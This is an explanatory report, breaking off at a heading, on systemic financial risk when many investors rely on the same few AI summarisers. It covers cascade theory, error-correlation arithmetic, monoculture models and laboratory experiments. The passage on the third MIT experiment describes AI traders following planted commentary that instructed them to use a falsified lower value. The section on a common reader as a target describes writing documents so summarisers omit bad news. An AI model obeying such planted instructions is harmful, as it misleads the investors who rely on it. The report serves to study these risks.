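# Systemic risk from many people relying on the same few AI summarisers

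## How one wrong summary could move many people at once

An AI summariser is a product that uses a language model to condense documents or answer questions about them. Examples include chatbots, the answers at the top of search pages, notification digests on phones and the summaries on traders' news terminals. Many people now read news, company filings and official warnings through these products. The products rely on relatively few model families, which are lines of related models such as Claude or Gemini. Each family comes from one company, called its provider.

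When a model misreads a document, everyone who asks it about that document may get the same mistake. Most shared errors like this are only a nuisance, but regulators and economists have begun to ask whether one could create systemic risk, the risk that a fault spreads until a whole system, such as a market or the banks, stops working normally. Nobody has traced a market crisis to a shared AI summary. The case for the risk rests on a causal argument, laboratory evidence on some of its steps, and much older economic research on how crowds come to make the same mistake.

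### The chain from misreading to crisis

For a wrong summary to do damage on that scale, four things have to happen in a row:

1. A summariser misreads a document. It drops the key fact, reverses a meaning or adds something that the document does not contain.
2. Many readers receive the same mistake at about the same time.
3. Enough of them act on it before anyone checks the original.
4. The market or the bank amplifies their actions, so that the harm outgrows the first orders or withdrawals.

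A wrong summary can cause a crisis only if many people see it, few of them check the source, and better-informed traders don't reverse the effect. Suppose a regional bank reports in a filing that it has sold $2 billion of doubtful loans, and a popular chatbot summarises this as a $2 billion loss. Little happens if only a dozen depositors ask the chatbot, or if thousands ask but most of them open the filing. Even if thousands sell the bank's shares, traders who have read the filing can buy at a discount until the price recovers. The sellers lose money to the buyers, but the bank is as sound as it was.

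The chances therefore multiply. If a document had a one-in-ten chance of passing each step, the whole chain would run once in ten thousand documents. These figures are only for illustration, as nobody has good estimates. Companies in the United States alone file many times that number of documents every year, so at those odds the chain would still run many times a year. The steps also depend on one another. In a nervous week people act faster and check less, and fewer buyers are ready to take what they sell, so the conditions that let an error through at one step tend to let it through at the next.

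There is some evidence for the early steps. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, who asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of a 25-second animated clip and a near-identical version, both showing a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. When people watched a clip and then read a summary with a wrong detail, their memory of the clip shifted towards the summary. Checking the original is a weaker defence than one might hope if even people who have seen it can end up trusting the summary. However, the participants had no money at stake, and a video clip is very different from a bank's accounts.

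Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues come closest to describing the whole chain in a policy note that draws on their December 2025 report for advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board. In their account, a model's plausible but false output leads many people into similar positions. Holders of an asset that they had treated as safe then start to worry about every piece of news on it, which can lead to runs and fire sales (hurried sales at almost any price). Cecchetti and colleagues add that people quickly abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, so the discovery of an error could itself set off a rush as everyone who had relied on the model drops its advice at once. They offer this as a mechanism and do not estimate its probability.

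### Copying others and reading the same thing

Writers on AI and finance often call this danger herding. Gensler (2023), in *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, warned as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that AI could promote herding because many people would get the same signal from one underlying model. Economists mostly use the word more narrowly, for copying others instead of acting on one's own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, count an investor as herding if she would have made an investment on her own but drops it when she finds that others have decided against it. She has to know what the others decided, whereas the people in Gensler's warning need not know anything about each other to act alike, because they have read the same thing.

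The two kinds of correlated action have different causes and respond to different remedies. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), the classic account of copying, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, at 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private hint of equal quality, and 99 of the hints favour B. The one person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person can infer that hint, which cancels her own and leaves only general opinion, so she goes to A as well. Since she would have gone there whatever her hint, the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people eat at A, although together they held nearly conclusive evidence for B.

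Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this pattern an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person does best to follow those before her, whatever her own information suggests. In their basic model, if the first two people make the same choice, everyone after them makes it too, even those whose private signals favour the other option. Cascades are often wrong. Bikhchandani and Sharma report that if each private signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice with a probability of 0.434. One person acting alone would be wrong with a probability of 0.45, so even a very large crowd does little better. Because cascades rest on the information of a few early movers, a little public news can reverse them.

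Now suppose that the 100 diners never see each other. Each asks the same chatbot at home which restaurant is better, the chatbot has misread a review, and all 100 go to A. Nobody copied anyone else, so the order of arrival made no difference and the crowd needed no time to form.

Banerjee's remedy fails here too. He shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few choosers from seeing what anyone else does. Those choosers would then have to use their own hints, and many independent hints together reveal the truth. But if they all consult one chatbot, they share a single hint, so isolating them achieves nothing.

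Bikhchandani and Sharma use the term "spurious herding" for people reacting alike to the same information. Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, after which many investors sell shares, each for the same good reason. They call this outcome efficient, and it is when rates really have risen. But that depends on the shared information being right, so it does not apply when a thousand people sell because a summary reported a loss that never occurred.

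The two are hard to tell apart in trading records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) pointed out that earlier empirical studies had labelled clusters of similar trades as herding, when a common reaction to public announcements could have produced them. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest first subtracting the effect of real changes in what assets are worth, then treating any remaining clustering as possible copying. But a shared AI error doesn't change what an asset is worth, so the trades it caused would remain and could be mistaken for copying. The lack of any traced case is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

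The mechanisms can also reinforce each other. In the cascade model, the third person follows the first two people's matching choices over her own view because she treats those choices as two separate pieces of evidence. If the first two people used the same summariser, she is counting one piece of evidence twice. A shared error could therefore start a cascade that includes people who never saw the summary.

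A common source can reduce the variety of information in a market even when it is accurate. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models investors who each hold a private clue and also use AI to analyse public records. As the analysis improves, a private clue adds less to it, and investors trade less on the clue. In one calculation, the precision with which prices reveal private news falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.07 after investors have adopted it and retrained their algorithms on the new prices. Shimao also gave two language models the same company data and a hypothetical private research estimate. The newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response to the estimate than the older one's, a small effect measured over 50 cases. Shimao also finds that prices become more useful to people who cannot do the analysis themselves. But investors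 who put less weight on private clues are less likely to notice when a summary is wrong, because those clues are what would contradict it.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

It is natural to think that individual mistakes wash out in a large crowd. Whether they do depends on error correlation, that is, on how far people tend to be wrong about the same things in the same direction. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula to make this exact. They apply it to the part of AI traders' behaviour that does not push a price towards its true value. It works equally well for readers' errors:

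Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of readers. σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of one reader's error, which measures how widely it varies around its average. ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two readers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two readers are always wrong together. The result measures how much the readers' average error varies from one document to the next.

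The first term shrinks as N grows because unrelated errors cancel, as when one reader is too gloomy and another too cheerful. The second term does not depend on N. A crowd of N readers contributes N individual variances and N(N − 1) pairings of one reader with another, and averaging divides the total by N². The contribution of the individual variances therefore shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the number of pairings grows about as fast as N², so the contribution of any correlation between readers remains. Ross and colleagues call this remainder a floor. With a correlation of 0.25, even a million readers cancel out each other's errors no better than four independent readers would.

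The floor can be illustrated with a thousand people who each read a summary of the same document and face a 1% chance that it is wrong. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, the people are split equally among four models that err independently of each other. In the third, everyone uses one model and gets the same summary.

| | Average number wrong | Chance that 50 or more are wrong | Chance that 250 or more are wrong | Chance that all 1,000 are wrong |
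|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | practically nil | practically nil | practically nil |
| Four models | 10 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One model | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average number of misled readers is ten in every row, so an auditor who checked summaries one at a time would find the same 1% error rate in all three worlds. The worlds differ only in their extremes. If errors are independent, the number of misled readers is rarely far from ten, and the odds of it reaching fifty are below one in a billion billion. But when everyone uses one model, nobody is misled on 99 documents out of 100, and all thousand readers are misled on the other.

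In the row for four models, serious shared errors are almost four times as frequent as with a single model, because any of the four can make one, but each error reaches only a quarter of the readers. Whether four models are safer than one depends on how many mistaken sellers it takes to tip the market. If 250 are enough, four models are worse. If it takes 500, at least two models have to fail on the same document, and the chance of that is about 0.06%, compared with a 1% chance of failure with a single model.

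All this assumes that the four models err independently. Ross and colleagues divide the errors of a mixed population into a part from each model family's design and training, a part from surroundings that every model shares, and noise specific to each user. Readers who use different families don't share the family part, but they still share the surroundings, which include the document itself. A badly worded filing or a false news story can mislead every model at once. Suppose that a fifth of the 1% error rate comes from such documents. The chance that all thousand readers are wrong together then rises from one in 100 million to about one in 500, with no change in the average. How strongly real models' errors correlate has to be measured. Ross and colleagues found a positive correlation among the seven models they compared, before they tested the consequences in a simulated market.

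Reliance on one model can also create this risk within a single firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system of 21 AI agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. It warns that if all the agents run on the same language model, the apparent spread across 21 methods can collapse into "a single hidden bet". The risk lies mainly in how the agents judge one another's work, because their underlying calculations are conventional and do differ. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank found a similar problem across firms, where the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

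### Where opinion divides

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how much it matters. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that shared AI readers make markets fragile. Breeden (2026), of the Bank of England, likewise warned in *Agents of change* that AI agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress. Another view is that AI readers make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models in trading experiments relied mostly on private information and followed the crowd less than people do. A third view is that AI summaries add little to an old weakness, since investors were reacting together to the same headlines and announcements long before chatbots existed. These views overlap, and Cook (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, mentions both the danger of more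 correlated trading and Hansen and Lee's reassuring result in the speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*. The disagreement is largely about how many people depend on the same few models, whether different models make the same mistakes, what readers do when a summary is wrong, whether a wrong summary could cause a run on bank deposits, and which safeguards would stop it. These are mostly questions of fact.

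## The view that shared AI readers make markets fragile

On this view, the danger grows as summarisers improve. Few people use a poor summariser, and those who do check its output. As it gets better, it gains users until almost everyone reads the same account of a document, and the market loses the differences of opinion that normally keep it steady. When some people misjudge a share, others who disagree usually take the other side of the trade, but there may be nobody to do so if everyone has read the same summary.

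### Better for each user, worse for all of them

This worry draws on the theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single crop variety does well until a disease arrives that it cannot resist. A shared algorithm seems to involve a similar trade-off, with better decisions in ordinary times but a worse disaster now and then. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that sharing an algorithm can do more harm than good even if no disaster occurs.

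In their example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate. The evaluators make separate mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Suppose the algorithm ranks A first and C second, while one firm's evaluator ranks B first, and B is better than C. If that firm trusts its evaluator and the other uses the algorithm, they hire A and B. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C.

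A small example with made-up numbers shows why both firms would choose the algorithm anyway. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, the more pairs of candidates a ranking puts in the wrong order, the less likely it is.

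| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Whatever the rival does, the algorithm is the better choice. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 123.6 each, although they would have got 124.1 each if neither had. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm. Its hire is worth 147 on average, against 143 with an evaluator.
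2. If the second firm uses the same list, it has to take the algorithm's second choice. That person is worth 100 on average, no more than a candidate drawn at random. An evaluator's fresh look at the two people left would have found someone worth 103.
3. Neither firm knows which of them will go first. A gain of 4 in first place outweighs a loss of 3 in second place, so each firm picks the algorithm.
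4. Each firm ignores what its choice does to the other. A firm with a better list takes the best candidate more often and leaves less behind. If both firms had used evaluators, the second hire would have been worth 105.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two general conditions, for evaluators of any quality there is a slightly better algorithm that produces this result. They compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver.

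But the effect is small and arises only in rather special circumstances. In the example above, the algorithm does harm only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range the firms do not both adopt it, and above it both gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They also describe ranking models in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps.

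Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since proved a limit on the damage in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (this is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper). In a more general version of the hiring model, firms that each choose their own advice achieve at least half of the best possible total, so monoculture is "not that bad". This guarantee requires the advice to be more likely right than wrong when comparing any two candidates. It weakens as the advice becomes more biased and disappears if the bias is unlimited. A summariser that misread a random 1% of documents would probably meet the condition, but one that always misread a certain kind of filing would not meet it for the companies that use that kind.

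Investors face much the same choice as the firms in the hiring model. An investor benefits from replacing her own reading of a filing with a better summary, and she has no reason to consider the harm to the market from losing an independent reading. But the hiring model doesn't include prices. In a market, people who misread a document move the price, others react to the new price, and the mistake can grow. People who think shared AI readers make markets fragile worry mostly about this feedback.

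### What the advisers and central bankers fear

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest diagnosis. It was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. It lists eleven existing features of AI that could contribute to a crisis, in order of importance, with the uniformity of models third and false output eighth. If many institutions rely on one model or data source, a flaw in it could make them all fail at once. The usual stress tests would not capture this well, because they track who owes money to whom, and institutions can share a model without owing each other anything.

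Their argument about trust is less obvious. AI advice that does well in good times wins people's confidence, and they then extend that confidence to tasks on which nobody has tested it. Meanwhile the models learn from historical data, which contain few crises. People may therefore rely on the models most heavily in just the conditions for which the models have had the least preparation. (The report's own executive summary began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, an AI summariser, which Cecchetti and colleagues say they edited extensively.)

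Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics calls this problem wrong-way risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides on financial stability, he writes, "When AI is needed the most, it knows the least." He thinks most institutions are likely to end up with the same few models, and writes that "[s]hared models harmonise beliefs and actions". People differ more, which steadies the market. When institutions with the same model all decide to sell, nobody is buying, and the price falls further than the news justifies.

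He also argues that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock, so the same wrong summary could do far more damage during a cash shortage than on a calm day. Danielsson and Uthemann's *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) uses a game-theoretic model, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. It concludes that AI makes crises faster and more severe.

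When a shock hits, every bank or fund must choose whether to sell and withdraw its money or to stay. If the shock is minor, staying is best. If a crisis is coming, the first to leave get the best prices, so each firm gains by guessing what the majority will do and doing it sooner. AI systems can make that guess and act on it very quickly, and Danielsson thinks that a crisis which once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Systems built on the same few models are also more likely to make the same guess. He accepts that this can help the market, since AI systems that judge a shock to be harmless will hold on and perhaps buy. His main claim is that the market may be calmer on most days but have worse crises.

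Central bankers have also raised this concern, though they are more cautious about the present. According to Breeden, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. That is only partly reassuring, because research consists largely of reading, and firms can pick up the same misreading at that stage even if a person places every order. The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to learn which features of AI agents lead them to herd.

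Central bank officials issued more warnings in November 2026. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that AI trading agents could amplify volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Four days after that report, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed the case of traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

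*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a shared misreading, in which several insurers use one language model to read legal documents. The model mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed, and the error enters all their calculations at once. Even a correction could affect many insurers at once. If an improved model raised its estimate of flood risk in one region, several insurers might cut coverage there at the same time. But the insurers hold different policies and run their own calculations on top of the shared model, so the same error can cost one of them a great deal and another almost nothing. Likewise, a shared error leads investors to make the same trade only if they hold similar positions and follow similar rules.

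Cecchetti and colleagues also say that the risks they identify come from how firms and societies choose to use the technology and are "not inherent to AI".

### The MIT experiments

The main experimental evidence for this view comes from Ross and colleagues, a group based mostly at MIT that includes the financial economist Andrew Lo. They start from fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given its true prospects, as opposed to its current price. They then split each trader's action into two parts:

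Action = λ × gap + residual

The gap is the fundamental value minus the price, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the trader responds to it. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part of the action is the buying prompted by the $20 gap, which pushes the price towards fundamental value. The residual is the non-corrective part, which comes from all other influences on the trader, such as a recent trend, a shortage of cash or a gloomy commentary. It need not be a mistake. But if the residuals of many traders correlate, they do not cancel out, as the variance formula in the previous section shows.

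Ross and colleagues tested whether language models react alike by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, removed the part of its trades that the gap explained, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. These residuals correlated, and more strongly in pairs of more capable models. The study measured capability by scores on two general measures unrelated to trading. Together with a control for whether the two models shared a provider, capability accounted for 47.5% of the variation in correlation between pairs on one measure and 58% on the other. Sharing a provider made no significant difference.

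A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010, however many were added. Averaging therefore removes at most about half of the variance, which is roughly what two independent models would achieve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar floor mathematically for systems that share a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. A simulation with up to 2,048 systems closely matched the formula.

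The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent evidence. The evidence on providers is even weaker. Ross and colleagues list benchmark scores for eight models, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven took part, only three pairs can have shared a provider. That is too few to show that sharing a provider doesn't matter. The experiment also shows only that models react alike, not that they misread information in the same way. The researchers removed only the effect of the gap, so two models that both sensibly bought after favourable analyst opinions would count as correlated.

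The second experiment tested what happens when the information is right. The researchers simulated a market in one asset with AI traders, "noise traders" who place random orders, and a market maker who quotes prices to buy and sell. Each simulation ran for 100 rounds. The asset's fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The AI traders saw an imprecise signal of this value. The researchers tested three models separately and ran each condition five times.

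The larger the AI traders' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to fundamental value. When they were the only traders apart from the market maker, the average gap between the two was about 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded on it more aggressively, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously. Acting alike did no harm here because the traders were all pushing the price towards fundamental value.

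The third experiment used the same market but added eight pieces of commentary, which every AI trader read in every round. In one version, the pieces were ordinary remarks, some favourable and some not. In the other, each piece contained a claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure.

With mixed commentary, the AI traders still beat the noise traders. With false commentary, the average pricing error rose steeply with the AI traders' share of the market, and at full participation it reached five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. When the fundamental value jumps to 120 and the price is still near 100, a trader ought to buy. But a trader who first marks the 120 down by 27% gets about 88, concludes that the asset is too expensive and sells. The proportion of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell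 from 100% with mixed commentary to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which is worse than chance, with false commentary.

This is the most striking result for the fragility view, but it is weaker evidence than its headline number makes it seem. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, in a simplified market with a single asset. The commentary told the agents how to trade, and if they all obeyed, the price would settle 25–30% below fundamental value, so the experimenters largely set the size of the error themselves. The models read the commentary correctly, but the commentary itself was false, so the experiment tests what happens after a shared error has reached everyone, not how often a summariser makes one. Finally, the only other investors traded at random, so there were no better-informed buyers to push the price back up.

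The experiments show that the same kind of trader can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on what everyone has read. Tests of a single model would not reveal this, because each trader in the third experiment acted reasonably on the information it had.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, addresses one of the limits by simulating a market of 20 shares, based on real returns from 1990 to 2022, in which AI agents manage clients' savings. With chatbot use spread as unevenly across providers as it was in September 2026, the clients' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in views comes from clients' personal circumstances. If these made no difference, the same formula would give about 1.2 investors.

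Yet a more concentrated market for AI models did not lead to more market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. People who share an opinion about a company mostly move money between shares, so they crowd into or out of single shares while the market as a whole hardly moves. The market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as those that reduce every client's holdings when volatility rises or losses pass a limit. With these rules running daily, the worst episodes of selling were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as under an older kind of automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client about once a month.

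Kohli's results narrow the fragility view considerably. A misread filing usually concerns one company, and on those results most of the damage would stay with that company's shares. It could spread if the company were a large bank, or if the fall were big enough to trigger the automatic rules elsewhere. Concentration did matter for tampering with a provider's model, the effects of which would reach about 5.7 times as far as in a market with many providers of similar size.

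### Falling into step

The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a conference session in May, includes a talk by Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT. He described a simulation in which AI traders watch the whole market and adapt to what they see. Once they made up about 6% of the market, or even less, it rapidly synchronised and went through "a series of rotating crises". Kedrosky compared this to the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which shook itself apart in a high wind. The 6% figure is alarming, but it is among the least documented in this debate.

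He introduced the work as "purely experimental", in a talk of about ten minutes that gave few details of the method. The 6% is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not a reliable threshold for real markets. The mechanism also differs from that of a shared summary, because Kedrosky's traders synchronise by observing one another. This is a fast version of the copying that Banerjee described.

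Kedrosky also told two stories from outside the laboratory. In the first, AI-generated social media posts garbled a Nike warranty that covers manufacturing defects for two years, and people began returning shoes with ordinary wear to the shops. Here a shared misreading led many people to act, although the account is second-hand and the stakes were low. The second concerns prediction markets, where people bet on events such as which words a politician will use at a press conference. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that bettors overestimate the chance that the listed words will be said, so betting against all of them made money. Kedrosky said that automated traders flooded in to make those bets within about two hours, and the profit soon vanished. The article was right, so the rush corrected the prices, but it would presumably have been just as fast if the article had been wrong or the programs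 had misread it.

Another member of the panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault, doubted that AI must make investors more alike. He noted that one online marketplace sells more than 4,000 data sets, and that funds running the same algorithm on different data will get different signals. This is a good argument when investors look for unusual data, but a weaker one when they are reading an earnings report or an official warning, because they all start from the same document.

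### A shared failure to react

A shared error can also stop people from acting. In another simulation from the Atlanta Fed session, Kedrosky's team gave language models seven thinly disguised episodes from financial history, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to overreact to trivial events and underreact to real crises. Kedrosky cited research in which a medical chatbot showed the same pattern with patients. He thinks this happens because the models learn from what people have written, and people are bad at judging extremes.

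Suppose a bank mentions in a footnote that its largest lender may withdraw, and the popular summarisers all omit the footnote. Nobody sells the bank's shares, other banks keep lending to it, and investors reassured by the steady share price buy more. Trading records show nothing unusual because they don't include the sell orders people would have placed if they had known about the footnote. When the lender does withdraw, everyone finds out within the same hour, and the price falls much further than it would have if a few careful readers had been selling for months.

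In Ross and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of the corrective part, because traders do not respond to a gap between price and value that they cannot see. The researchers' experiments could not produce this failure because every AI trader received a signal of the true value. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a similar failure. If everyone's model underestimates the same rare disaster, institutions take similar risks, and a rush for the exit can begin as soon as news of the danger arrives, even if the disaster never happens.

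Supervisors are supposed to notice what single firms miss, but Danielsson expects most of them to use the same models as the firms they oversee. He writes that nobody will then notice a vulnerability the model does not detect. When every institution reports the same picture, officials may take the agreement as confirmation that it is correct.

Many panics are unfounded, so a model that tells people not to sell may help them. That advice is dangerous when the bad news is true and everyone receives it, because then no minority sells early and warns the others.

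### A common reader as a target

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but a summariser that everyone uses is also worth manipulating. When a thousand analysts each read a company's report in their own way, a misleading passage will fool some of them and alert others. If they all depend on one summariser, a passage that it misreports will mislead them all, and the reward for finding such a passage grows with the number of users. Companies that know this have a reason to write for the summariser. Much of the result will be harmless or even useful, such as clearer headings and plainer tables, but companies can also benefit from presenting bad news in a form that summarisers tend to leave out.

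Ross and colleagues describe a contest in medicine that may also develop in financial markets. In their account, American hospitals' AI tools can write up treatments to maximise what insurers pay, while insurers' AI tools read the same records to minimise it. Each side adapts to the other, and neither has much reason to bring the bill closer to what the care was worth. They offer this as an application of their theory and have no data on it. If investors' and companies' models end up in a similar contest, errors in summaries will tend to favour whoever wrote the document instead of being random.

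Outright fraud is the extreme case. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that criminals could use AI to persuade investors to take a position and then bet against them. Danielsson recalls a similar fraud from 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until people discovered the hoax. He is more worried that an attacker can choose when to act. Signs of stress in financial markets are easy to observe, so anyone with a convincing false report can hold it until buyers are scarce and few people have time to check it.

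## The view that AI readers make markets calmer

The opposing view starts from the failings of human investors, who skip most of what companies publish, sell in a panic and buy what their neighbours are buying. A language model can read every filing, and it has no savings to lose. If investors hand more of their reading and deciding to such models, prices should stay closer to fundamental value and bubbles should be rarer. The best evidence for this comes from laboratory markets, where researchers know what the asset is worth and can give people and models the same task.

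### A herding experiment, repeated with machines

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated an experiment on herding that Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants were 32 employees of financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. They traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, at a price that started at 50. Each trader privately saw a coloured signal that was right 70% of the time. White indicated a value of 100 and blue a value of 0. Everyone could also see the price and the earlier trades.

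Before each trade, the participants stated what they would do on a white signal and what they would do on a blue one. A computer then picked one participant, drew a signal and carried out the matching decision, and an automated market maker adjusted the price. The pair of answers shows whether a trader is using the signal. Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue. A trader who would make the same trade on either colour is in a cascade. The cascade is herding if the trade goes with the majority of earlier trades, and contrarian if it goes against them.

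Cipriani and Guarino ran two versions of their experiment. In the certain-news version, everybody knows that the value has moved to 0 or 100. The price already reflects whatever earlier trades have revealed, so a trader never gains by ignoring their own signal. In the uncertain-news version, the market maker sees only a 15% chance that anything has happened and treats most trades as noise. The traders know that something has happened, because they get signals only if it has. The price therefore moves too slowly, and traders can profit by following the crowd.

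Hansen and Lee give a case from the uncertain-news version in which earlier traders have bought four times, sold once and done nothing once. The arithmetic runs as follows:

1. For the market maker, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 1.17, and each sale divides them by the same figure. Three more purchases than sales give odds of about 1.6 to 1, which means a price of 62.
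2. An informed trader knows that each earlier trade had a 95% chance of coming from someone with a signal. For her the factor is about 2.26, and the odds are about 11.5 to 1.
3. A blue signal multiplies her odds by 3/7, to about 4.9 to 1. The asset is then worth about 83 to her.
4. She should buy at 62 even on bad news.

Hansen and Lee replaced the traders with four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table gives the average for the four models, as a percentage of all decisions. Hansen and Lee estimated the split of people's cascades. Some cascades fall under neither heading, because earlier purchases and sales were equal.

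| | People, certain news | Models, certain news | People, uncertain news | Models, uncertain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follows one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Same trade on either signal (cascade) | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| – of which herding | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |
| – of which contrarian | 8.9 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
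| Trades against both signals | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The models never herded in either version, but the professionals herded in only about 5% or 6% of their decisions, so there was little herding to remove. A larger difference is that people often refused to trade. The models also varied widely around their average. With certain news, Llama 3 was rational in 98% of its decisions, while Nova Pro was rational in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%, both worse than the people. Those two mostly declined to trade on one of the colours.

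To see how this would affect prices, Hansen and Lee simulated longer markets of 100 trading periods, with traders who behaved as they had in the experiments. Prices reached fundamental value sooner when models traded than when only people did, even if people made up half of the traders.

### Why the models ignored the crowd

The models avoided herding mainly because they gave little weight to what others had done. In the case above, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a white signal (a 70% chance of 100) and at 30 after a blue one. The price was 62, so it chose to buy on white and sell on blue. The correct values were 96 and 83. About 63% of the models' explanations used the signal alone. Following the crowd would have been the profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions with uncertain news, but they did not follow it in any of these cases.

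The contrarian trades have the same cause. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, two agents chose to buy on either colour, and one explained that the asset was still worth 30 even on bad news. It overlooked why the price was so low. Such buying does steady a falling market, but it is less reassuring than if it came from good judgement. It resembles the tendency Kedrosky reported for models to underreact to real crises.

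Telling the models to maximise profit changed very little. Hansen and Lee gave them profiles such as a professional trader who maximises profits for the firm, and a "human" moved partly by greed and fear. Neither profile produced much herding, and neither did a reward of a million pounds for each unit of play money.

The models did herd when the researchers told them, round by round, that following the crowd was the best choice. With uncertain news, herding then rose from 0% to 47% of decisions and the rational share fell from 97% to 19%, though Nova Pro still never herded. The average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A real trading firm has nobody to tell its models when the crowd is right, but it has a financial incentive to train them to learn more from other people's trades. The models' tendency not to herd may therefore not last in commercial use.

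### Markets without large bubbles

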